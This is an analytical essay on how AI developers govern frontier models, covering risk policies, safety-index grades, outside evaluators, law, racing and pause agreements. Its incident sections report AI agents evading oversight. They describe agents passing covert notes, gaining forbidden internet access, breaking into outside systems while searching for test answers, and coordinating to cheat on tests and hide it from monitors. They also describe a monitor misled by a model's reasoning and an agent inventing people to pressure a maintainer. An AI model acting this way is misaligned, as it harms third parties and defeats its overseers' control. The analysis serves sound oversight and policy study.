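Rules that apply only at public release would miss most of the danger from self-improving AI, because a company would use such a system in its own research first. Anthropic's policy covers internal models that could pose significantly more risk than earlier ones, and always covers those that do large-scale research autonomously. The company has 30 days after identifying such a model to publish an analysis of it, which is a long time if the model is helping to build its successor. Anthropic itself identifies these models, so it also decides when the 30 days begin.

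Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before each internal deployment, automated monitoring of what models do inside the company, and barriers meant to block dangerous actions. It also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which may catch mistakes but can't count as independent scrutiny of Claude. According to the Index, OpenAI should evaluate risks before a model goes into broad internal use, not afterwards.

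A developer's willingness to let outside critics in is better evidence of good governance than a statement of principles, because the critics may find faults. METR has tested the systems that monitor internal agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It also ran a pilot study of misalignment risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Its list of partners in such pilots also includes Amazon, but not xAI, Mistral or the Chinese developers. Absence from the list doesn't prove bad governance, because METR can't visit everyone and a company could use another evaluator.

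Even a company with detailed rules may fail to notice that a safeguard isn't working. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter that was part of its protection against chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier. The lapse counts against Anthropic's governance, but disclosing it counts in the company's favour, because a worse company might never have found such a gap, or might have found it and kept quiet.

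### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Index is the main attempt to grade companies side by side. In the July 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that companies could choose to answer. The experts gave a grade in each of six areas, and the Future of Life Institute averaged them. Future of Life Institute's two-page summary gives these results, including the three areas that bear most directly on control:

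| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Safety framework | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
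| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The gap between the top three developers and the rest is large enough to take seriously, unlike small differences in score. OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December. Its later fall to a C reflects a drop of 0.03 points that crossed the boundary between the two grades. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is more meaningful, although the list of indicators changed slightly between the two assessments.

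The Index is better at measuring openness than control. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing and only four concern existential safety, though the experts could weight them as they liked. Security against theft is not one of the six areas. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The summary's text gives the best grade for existential safety as C-, but its table gives it as D+. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, which may have influenced what it chose to measure, though the outside experts set the grades.

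The grades also don't take the Hugging Face break-in into account, because the experts considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before it happened. The Chinese companies' grades are hard to interpret because, according to the reviewers, they mostly reflect China's regulations and not the companies' own efforts. A company that follows strict rules without publishing much could look worse than it is.

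### What happened when Anthropic reached its threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has been tested in practice, starting with the company's risk report of February 2026, which put the risk of catastrophe from such research at very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff that was too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

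In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR had read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

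With the ninefold baseline in Anthropic's example, a speed-up of 1.97 means a gain of about 76 times in a year, compared with 81 times for a speed-up of 2. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. METR later estimated the speed-up at about 2, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but it made a close and uncertain call sound reassuring.

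Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). On 10 November the company amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

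The policy allows this, because an expected doubling counts, but its wording leaves unclear whether an outside review is then required. Anthropic must have a full outside review if a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the report omits information readers need to judge the risk. If only future models justify the finding, Anthropic could argue that no current model triggers the review. Anthropic has invited METR in anyway, so the ambiguity may not matter much in this case, but it would matter at a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny.

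The threshold did some good by giving METR a specific claim to check, and within three months Anthropic had changed its assessment from "not yet" to "met". It probably helped that the later statements were in a securities filing, where misleading investors is illegal.

### How free are the outside evaluators?

METR's reviews of Anthropic had different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

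METR had far more access for the November assessment of AI-driven research, but this time Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness because it also depends on how much the evaluators saw. The October reviewers had seen little worth hiding, while the November team had seen a lot. An evaluator with deep access and many redactions may tell the public more than one who publishes everything but has seen almost nothing. A better test is whether the company could have blocked an unwelcome conclusion, as it could in October. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published that month, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and gave up its veto over their reports, though it can still require narrow redactions.

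OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Four evaluators are harder to win over than one and can examine more of the company. But if each sees only its own part of the company, all four may miss a problem that falls between those parts.

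Both arrangements are voluntary, and an evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this for formal reviews. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, their organisations should not depend entirely on such work, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. But neither an evaluator nor the trust can make a company stop.

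### Warning signs in the systems themselves

Good governance also includes looking for signs that control is slipping, and deciding in advance how to respond. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes watching for seven:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing aligned;
- manipulating vulnerable people or the system's own operators;
- deceiving people by misrepresenting or leaving out key information;
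- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement;
- acquiring access or resources without permission;
- competently pursuing an unintended goal in a new situation;
- gradually drifting out of alignment during use.

The institute combines these signs with a scale borrowed from intelligence agencies. At level 0, nobody has seen any of the signs. At level 1, they appear only in research or controlled tests, at level 2 in isolated incidents in real use, and at level 3 in consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, controls have failed and corrective measures don't work.

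All seven signs had already appeared somewhere by February 2026, so a company that reports none probably isn't looking hard enough. The scale is less precise than it seems, because the signs overlap. An agent that hides a mistake to avoid being replaced could count as deceptive, scheming and resistant to correction, which is three signs from one case. It is also unclear whether level 4 requires all its conditions or only some. A developer could still use the scale if it settled these points in advance and attached an action to each level. The scale would be a poor way to compare companies, because the one with the best monitoring would look the most dangerous.

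### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now legally require some of this. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law protects staff who work on such risks if they report a serious danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports.

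SB 53 defines reportable loss of control narrowly. Developers have 15 days to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. That clause would not apply if a model copied itself to outside computers but hurt nobody. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

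New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers similar companies but gives them only 72 hours to report. The European Union's code of practice goes further, requiring developers of the most capable models to always assess four risks, including loss of control, and usually to use independent evaluators. If a model's weights leave the company, for example because the model copied itself, the developer must report it within five days, even if nobody was hurt. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds companies either way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

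These rules miss several kinds of developer that people worry about:

- **Rich start-ups with little revenue.** Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars in 2024 and 2025 before selling anything. Such a company escapes SB 53's heavier duties however capable its models are.
- **Efficient developers.** By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per word fragment, DeepSeek's V3 model of 2024 took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.
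- **Secret state projects.** The AI Act exempts military and national security uses, and no American state can inspect a Chinese government laboratory.
- **Companies that never release the model.** The EU's duties are tied to putting a model on the European market, so they may not reach a system that a foreign company uses only to build its successor.

The laws therefore apply most firmly to the companies that already publish the most. Even the laws' sponsors think the laws are not enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), who represent New York, Illinois and California, wrote that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

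### Rules under pressure

A written policy is most useful when it forces a company to make a large sacrifice, but so far companies have tended to change the policy first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. The Index's three highest-ranked companies are among them. When Anthropic gave up its pledge in February, Semafor quoted an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That was equally true when Anthropic made the pledge, but keeping it required a much smaller sacrifice then.

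Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The technology changes quickly and Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, so frequent revision isn't a bad sign in itself. But a company that keeps revising its rules can always comply with them and still end up doing what the original rules forbade. SB 53 has the same weakness. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

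A board's formal power can also fail when the board uses it. OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, the board could not make it last, and a governance chart would not have shown that weakness.

The best evidence of how well a company is governed is whether it has followed its rules when doing so hurt its interests, by delaying a profitable model, publishing an embarrassing finding, or showing a critic something it would rather have hidden. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently done some of these things for outside evaluators. Neither has yet had to decide whether to halt a leading model because an evaluator said it was unsafe.

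## Are the leading developers likelier to lose control than the careless ones?

Leading developers can be more likely to lose control than careless ones, even if they take far more precautions, because they are more likely to build something dangerous. How much their precautions help depends on whether any precautions would work on a self-improving system, which nobody has yet been able to test. The closest evidence comes from 2026, when several leading companies learned that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

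### Getting there and failing there

A developer's risk is the chance that it reaches dangerous self-improvement before anybody has a defence, multiplied by the chance that it then loses control. Suppose a careful leader is 80 per cent likely to get there and 10 per cent likely to lose control if it does. Its risk is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent. A careless laggard that is 40 per cent likely to lose control but only 20 per cent likely to get there has the same risk (0.2 × 0.4).

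If the laggard steals the leader's model, its chance of building self-improving AI might rise to 50 per cent, and its risk of losing control to 20 per cent. The leader's risk stays at 8 per cent, even though its poor security caused the increase in the laggard's risk.

| What changes | Leader's risk | Laggard's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 8% |
| The laggard steals the leader's model | 8% | 20% |
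| The leader hurries, which doubles its chance of failing | 16% | 8% |
| The leader develops a defence early, which halves the laggard's chance of getting there before one exists | 8% | 4% |
| There is a 20% chance that no method of control works | 22% | 10% |
| There is a 20% chance that no method works, and the laggard steals the model | 22% | 26% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the possibility that no method works for anyone raises the leader's risk more than the laggard's. If that possibility has a 20 per cent chance, the leader's chance of failing rises from 10 to 28 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), and the laggard's from 40 to 52 per cent. The laggard is then less than twice as likely to fail, while the leader is four times as likely to reach self-improving AI, so the leader is more dangerous overall. Even if the laggard steals the model, the leader is more dangerous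 once the chance that no method works exceeds about 29 per cent.

The leading developers seem likely to reach self-improving AI. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic openly intend to have AI do most of their research while people read AI-written reports on it. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Piper's title goes too far, since both companies intend to keep checking the work. But they won't have enough people to check most of it, so the plan that gets them to self-improving AI sooner probably also makes them more likely to lose control of it.

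### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents on separate tasks, with no permitted way to communicate, started leaving one another notes in shared software. They also gained internet access, which OpenAI had meant to block. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity crashed the software in July, the people leading the response didn't know about the notes or understand what they meant. They rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the notes, and restarted testing, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

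The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and many of them looked for the answers online instead of solving the problems. This led them to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones the agents discussed on the board. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but had read that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

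Some agents read the board and refused to join. Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then treated a "GO" message from another agent as permission and continued. Accepting permission this way is a bad sign for any plan in which AI systems supervise one another.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. In its first public account, two days later, OpenAI (2026) said it was tightening controls even though this would slow research.

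OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The models' behaviour was a failure of alignment, but OpenAI missed it mostly through carelessness.

### The German wiki

Other OpenAI agents had already done something similar in public. Over roughly two months they made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, where they swapped tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding the cheating from human monitors. According to Willison's timeline, a moderator began cleaning up on 2 June. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so the agents made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst in early July.

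Reuters reported that two outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for stray AI agents. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters published its story. The researchers think OpenAI found out in June, because visitors linked to the company looked at the wiki shortly before the edits stopped. If they are right, OpenAI kept quiet for about eleven weeks.

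Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It argued that the episode resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for what to report. Two days after Nolan's article, Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders had traced OpenAI's agents to 12 more websites.

### Anthropic's four cases

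OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic noticed test runs that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in test environments from an outside company, Irregular, had left the connection open.

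In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. An unreleased research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

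Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude's written reasoning treated the internet as part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that diagnosis. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness. It also found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

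### Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute

Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, and Irregular says it alerted all the affected companies in late July. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had done the same. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) adds that the news first came out in the press and that Meta promised a full account later.

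Google's case became public only on 18 September. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Gemini got into three organisations' systems in May. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the target as real.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents acted against real people or organisations. One agent, running on Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

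| Incident | Who found it | How the public learned | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | From OpenAI, two days after its alert but about eight weeks after staff saw the first signs | It paused some training, now monitors reasoning during tests, and expects staff to stop work if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes |
| OpenAI, German wiki (Nolan) | Outside researchers | From the press, about eleven weeks after most of the edits stopped | It promised a framework for disclosing such incidents |
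| Anthropic, four cases | Anthropic | From Anthropic, six days after it found the first three; the fourth was about eight months old | It blocks escape attempts as they happen and asks testers to verify that environments are sealed |
| Meta (Osmonbekov) | Apparently Irregular | From the press, within about two weeks of Irregular's alert | It promised a full account |
| Google (The Straits Times) | Apparently Irregular | From the press, about four months after the break-ins | Irregular changed its testing |
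| AISI | AISI | From AISI, after seven days | It requires a reason for giving a test internet access and is adding live monitoring |

The four companies in the table had the four highest scores in the AI Safety Index, so good grades didn't prevent this kind of failure. The grades match the companies' openness slightly better, since top-ranked Anthropic looked for its own cases while the press exposed those at Google and Meta. Four companies are too few to prove much, and the failures at Anthropic, Meta and Google aren't independent because they all involved Irregular's test environments.

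### Why these were warnings

None of these agents was designing its successor, and people could stop them once they knew what was happening. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had pursued goals beyond its assigned task or tried to evade oversight. All the incidents appear to be only "deviations" on the cost-based scale of Stix and colleagues.

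It is harder to argue that the OpenAI incident falls outside the European definition, which depends on whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For more than a week, OpenAI's agents did things that no one at the company had asked for or knew about. *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the expert Justin Bullock, who called it one of the first real "loss-of-control" scenarios. In Chin and colleagues' terms, OpenAI could still intervene but could no longer sense what was going on.

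The computer scientist Cal Newport reads the break-in as a sign of how unpredictable language models are, not of a rogue intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that AI has been cheating on tests for years and that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, but argues that what matters is that a misaligned AI went rogue. Both descriptions fit the facts. A company could lose control of an unpredictable system that has no grand plan, and the agents here were only trying to pass a test.

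The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had different causes but all happened in tests with weakened safeguards, not in ordinary use by customers. OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is less reassuring for people worried about self-improvement than for customers, because a company would first run a self-improving system internally, where safeguards have been weakest.

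Part of the OpenAI incident also began in training. During one run that contributed to the research model, elaborate cheating became more common and training rewarded it. A company that let AI manage such runs could pass the cheating on to each new model without anyone noticing.

### Why openness makes a company look worse

The number of incidents a company publishes is the number that happen, multiplied by the share it finds and the share of those it reports. A company that has five incidents, finds 80 per cent of them and reports all of those will publish four. A company that has 20, finds 20 per cent of them and reports 25 per cent of those will publish one. A ranking by published incidents would show the second company as safer.

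In 2026, for example, Google looked better than Anthropic on this measure until 18 September, although Gemini had broken into three organisations' systems in May. After finding its fourth case, Anthropic ran an automated scan of about 481 million records for more and found none of similar severity. A company that has published nothing may have had no incidents, failed to look for them, or decided not to disclose them.

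Even published failure rates can mislead. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. Much of the difference must come from the tests, since AISI had left internet access open and had wrongly led some agents to believe that their task had no permitted solution. Leading developers also run more tests on more capable models, which gives them more chances to fail.

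Disclosing an incident can hurt a company. After Meta's admission, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote a letter calling such mistakes in testing "unacceptable" and asking for federal rules on containment and disclosure. One analyst told Osmonbekov that the incidents would cause business problems for the companies involved. Companies therefore have reasons to say as little as possible, and Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, described Meta's statement as brief and vague. But a disclosure can also make a company look impressive. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful models.

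Disclosure is also not always voluntary. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI some credit for owning up quickly, but points out that Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the authorities.

The outside reviews of the incidents could have the same bias. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine roughly the week around the break-in and spend a few days at its offices. The review did not cover the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks and access to records from outside the period of its incidents. METR will probably find more faults at Anthropic simply because it can look for longer.

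### The case for a careful leader

Some people conclude that a careful developer should stay in the lead so that it has time for safety work when it reaches the dangerous stage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects racing but presents a good argument for it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every field of thought.) The argument is that safety researchers need the most capable models, because findings about weaker ones may not carry over and because strong models can do some of the safety research. If most safety progress depends on such models, slowing AI development would also slow that progress.

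Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 gives this view some support. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring the company was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month, and it flagged more than a tenth of them as faulty. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. A developer with a careless rival just behind it might feel unable to do the same.

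The checks seem to have been worthwhile. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. Since all these models were built with broadly similar methods, the difference suggests that a developer's care can lower its chance of failing, at least with present systems.

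However, racing to gain a lead also shortens the time available to prepare. Suppose two rivals would both reach dangerous self-improvement in 36 months if neither raced. If the careful one races, it gets there in 24 months, six months ahead of its rival. It loses 12 months of preparation and gains six months to work with the finished system before the rival catches up. This is worthwhile only if a month of safety work with that system achieves more than two months of work without it. Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models suggests that this is possible, but it is far from certain.

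The lead also has to last. In April Anthropic concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because Claude Mythos had become a worthwhile target for well-resourced attackers. If a rival steals the model one month into a six-month lead, the remaining five months are lost. The company also has to use that time for safety work while investors and customers want the next product. Anthropic doesn't rely on its lead alone, and says the world would benefit if the whole industry adopted, as soon as possible, a verifiable way to slow down together.

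### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write mainly about countries. For the sake of argument they accept that AGI may come soon and would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, and they still think that racing would leave even the likely winner worse off. Racing makes misaligned AI more likely, and misalignment is only one of five dangers on their list:

- A misaligned AI could take over.
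- Somebody could use an obedient AI to seize power.
- A country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid change could overwhelm one institution after another until society breaks down.
- People could gradually hand so much over to AI that they no longer steer events, even if each system does as its users ask.

If each of the five dangers independently had a 5 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 23 per cent. A careful winner that completely solved misalignment would lower this only to 19 per cent.

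*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) groups the dangers differently: a rival may overtake the country that started the race, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of AI altogether. Governments can't count or measure AI as easily as missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. A country might also strike early if it feared that AI would soon make its nuclear weapons useless. Some analysts reply that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, but the fear alone could make a crisis more dangerous. Even an excellent safety team at an American company could do little to reduce the risk of war.

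Both papers also warn that racing can provoke a rival into racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that a country might be right to race if its opponent were certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that each country can influence the other's choice. Rendall and colleagues don't think China yet appears determined to race to superintelligence.

This advice suits a government better than a company. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google could still race each other, whereas the American government could slow all three at once. China may also abandon its present restraint if it sees a chance to take the lead. Defenders of a careful leader could add that staying ahead isn't the same as racing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define as acting mainly to develop advanced AI sooner. A company that uses its lead to work on safety may not be racing by that definition,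 but its rivals will mostly see that it is ahead.

### If nobody could keep control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, thinks that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will lose control of it. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train models instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can't directly choose a model's aims or reliably identify them afterwards. They can learn from mistakes while a system is too weak to resist correction, but they may get no chance to recover from their first serious mistake with a stronger one. MIRI has therefore drafted an international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence.

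If the leader and the laggard were both 95 per cent likely to fail, the leader's risk would be 76 per cent and the laggard's 19 per cent. Good governance would then help only if it led the company to stop.

Anthropic's investigation supports parts of this argument. The company's tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, and afterwards it could not find a single root cause. A model's biased reasoning also misled one of the monitors meant to catch it.

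On the other hand, the company's newer models do better. In a simulated test that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation.

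MIRI could reply that people can still switch all these models off, so success with them is weak evidence about systems that could prevent a shutdown. The best answer is that developers might be able to proceed gradually, using systems they can control to learn how to control slightly stronger ones. But each step would have to be small enough for the old methods to keep working while people developed new ones, and rapid self-improvement would make the steps larger and closer together.

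### What the three sides disagree about

None of the three sides thinks a careless developer with a self-improving system would be safe, and all would welcome some kind of coordinated restraint. They disagree about how much care can lower a developer's chance of failing, and whether rivals would soon build such a system whatever the leader did.

| | Rivals would soon get there anyway | Rivals would slow down if the leader did |
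|---|---|---|
| **Care helps a lot** | Stay ahead and spend the lead on safety | Slow down and use the extra time |
| **Care hardly helps** | Seek a ban that binds everyone | Stop, and press others to do the same |

The case for a careful leader belongs in the top left, and MIRI is in the bottom left. Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Rendall are on the right because they think one side's restraint can influence the other's. So people can agree about how well run Anthropic is and still disagree about whether it should be building frontier models.

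Developers could gather evidence on how much care helps by checking whether safety methods that work on one generation of models still work on the next. There is less evidence about how rivals would react. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, but each did so after its own agents had misbehaved. These pauses are evidence that companies will slow down briefly when their own systems alarm them, but they don't show whether one company would slow down because another had.

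## What agreements could prevent a race?

An agreement could prevent a race if it made each developer confident that slowing down would not give a rival the lead. Proposals range from a voluntary pause among companies to a treaty that would halt work towards superintelligence for decades. More ambitious agreements are harder to evade, but they need more countries to agree and could do more damage if they collapse.

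| Design | Whom it binds | What it limits | Who decides | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause | Companies at or near the frontier | Frontier development | Not settled | The others can resume |
| Mandatory safety rules | The best-resourced developers | Development that fails a safety standard | Auditors, governments or an international body | Not settled |
| Limit on AI-driven research | Frontier developers | The speed of AI research, or its compute | National governments | Depends on national law |
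| Plan A | The United States and China, then others | The pace of AI progress everywhere | Governments, by bargaining | Diplomatic pressure and, as a last resort, destruction of data centres |
| MIRI's draft agreement | The United States, China and as many others as possible | Large training runs and some AI research | A council led by the two countries | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

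### A pause that depends on rivals

In its June paper on self-improvement, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. The pause would give safety research and society time to catch up.

This offer is weaker than a promise, and it takes effect only once somebody has built a way to check that everyone has stopped. Anthropic says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates, but it doesn't propose answers. If every company made the same offer, they might all carry on while waiting for somebody else to stop first. A fixed start date would solve this. Agreeing on an end would be harder, because a company that had finished its own safety work would want to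 resume before its rivals were ready.

The only penalty for cheating on a pause is that the others can resume work, and whether that deters cheating depends on how quickly they find out. If a company six months behind the leader secretly continues at its usual speed, it will still be four months behind if the others discover this after two months, but six months ahead if they take a year. The objection that a pause helps cheats is therefore strong when the pause is long and detection is slow. With a three-month pause, the leader would stay ahead even if nobody caught the cheat, but developers would have only three months for safety work.

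### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

An agreement between AI companies to pause development could break competition law. Companies that agree to produce less are usually running a cartel, and a pause would save AI companies a lot of money in training costs and delay new products that might undercut their existing ones. European Union competition law expressly covers agreements that limit technical development, and American law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. Good intentions may not be a defence, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety.

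Companies could reduce the legal risk by each deciding independently to slow down and then watching what the others did, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Parallel decisions are usually legal if the companies have not agreed to them. But companies that set a common date and inspected one another's research would be much closer to having an agreement. A law that ordered the slowdown would largely avoid this risk, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

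A slowdown that binds every company protects incumbents, whereas one that binds only the leaders lets smaller companies catch up. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's view that frontier safety rules should apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and not to start-ups, partly to avoid entrenching incumbents. Exempting start-ups makes sense as long as the rules apply to them once they approach the frontier. Otherwise investors could get round a pause by funding a new company.

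Regulators could also look at how the companies sell access to their existing models. A slowdown for safety would restrict the training of new models but leave companies free to sell as much access to existing ones as they could. If they cut supply or raised prices together, they would more likely be acting as a cartel.

### Safety standards that every developer must meet

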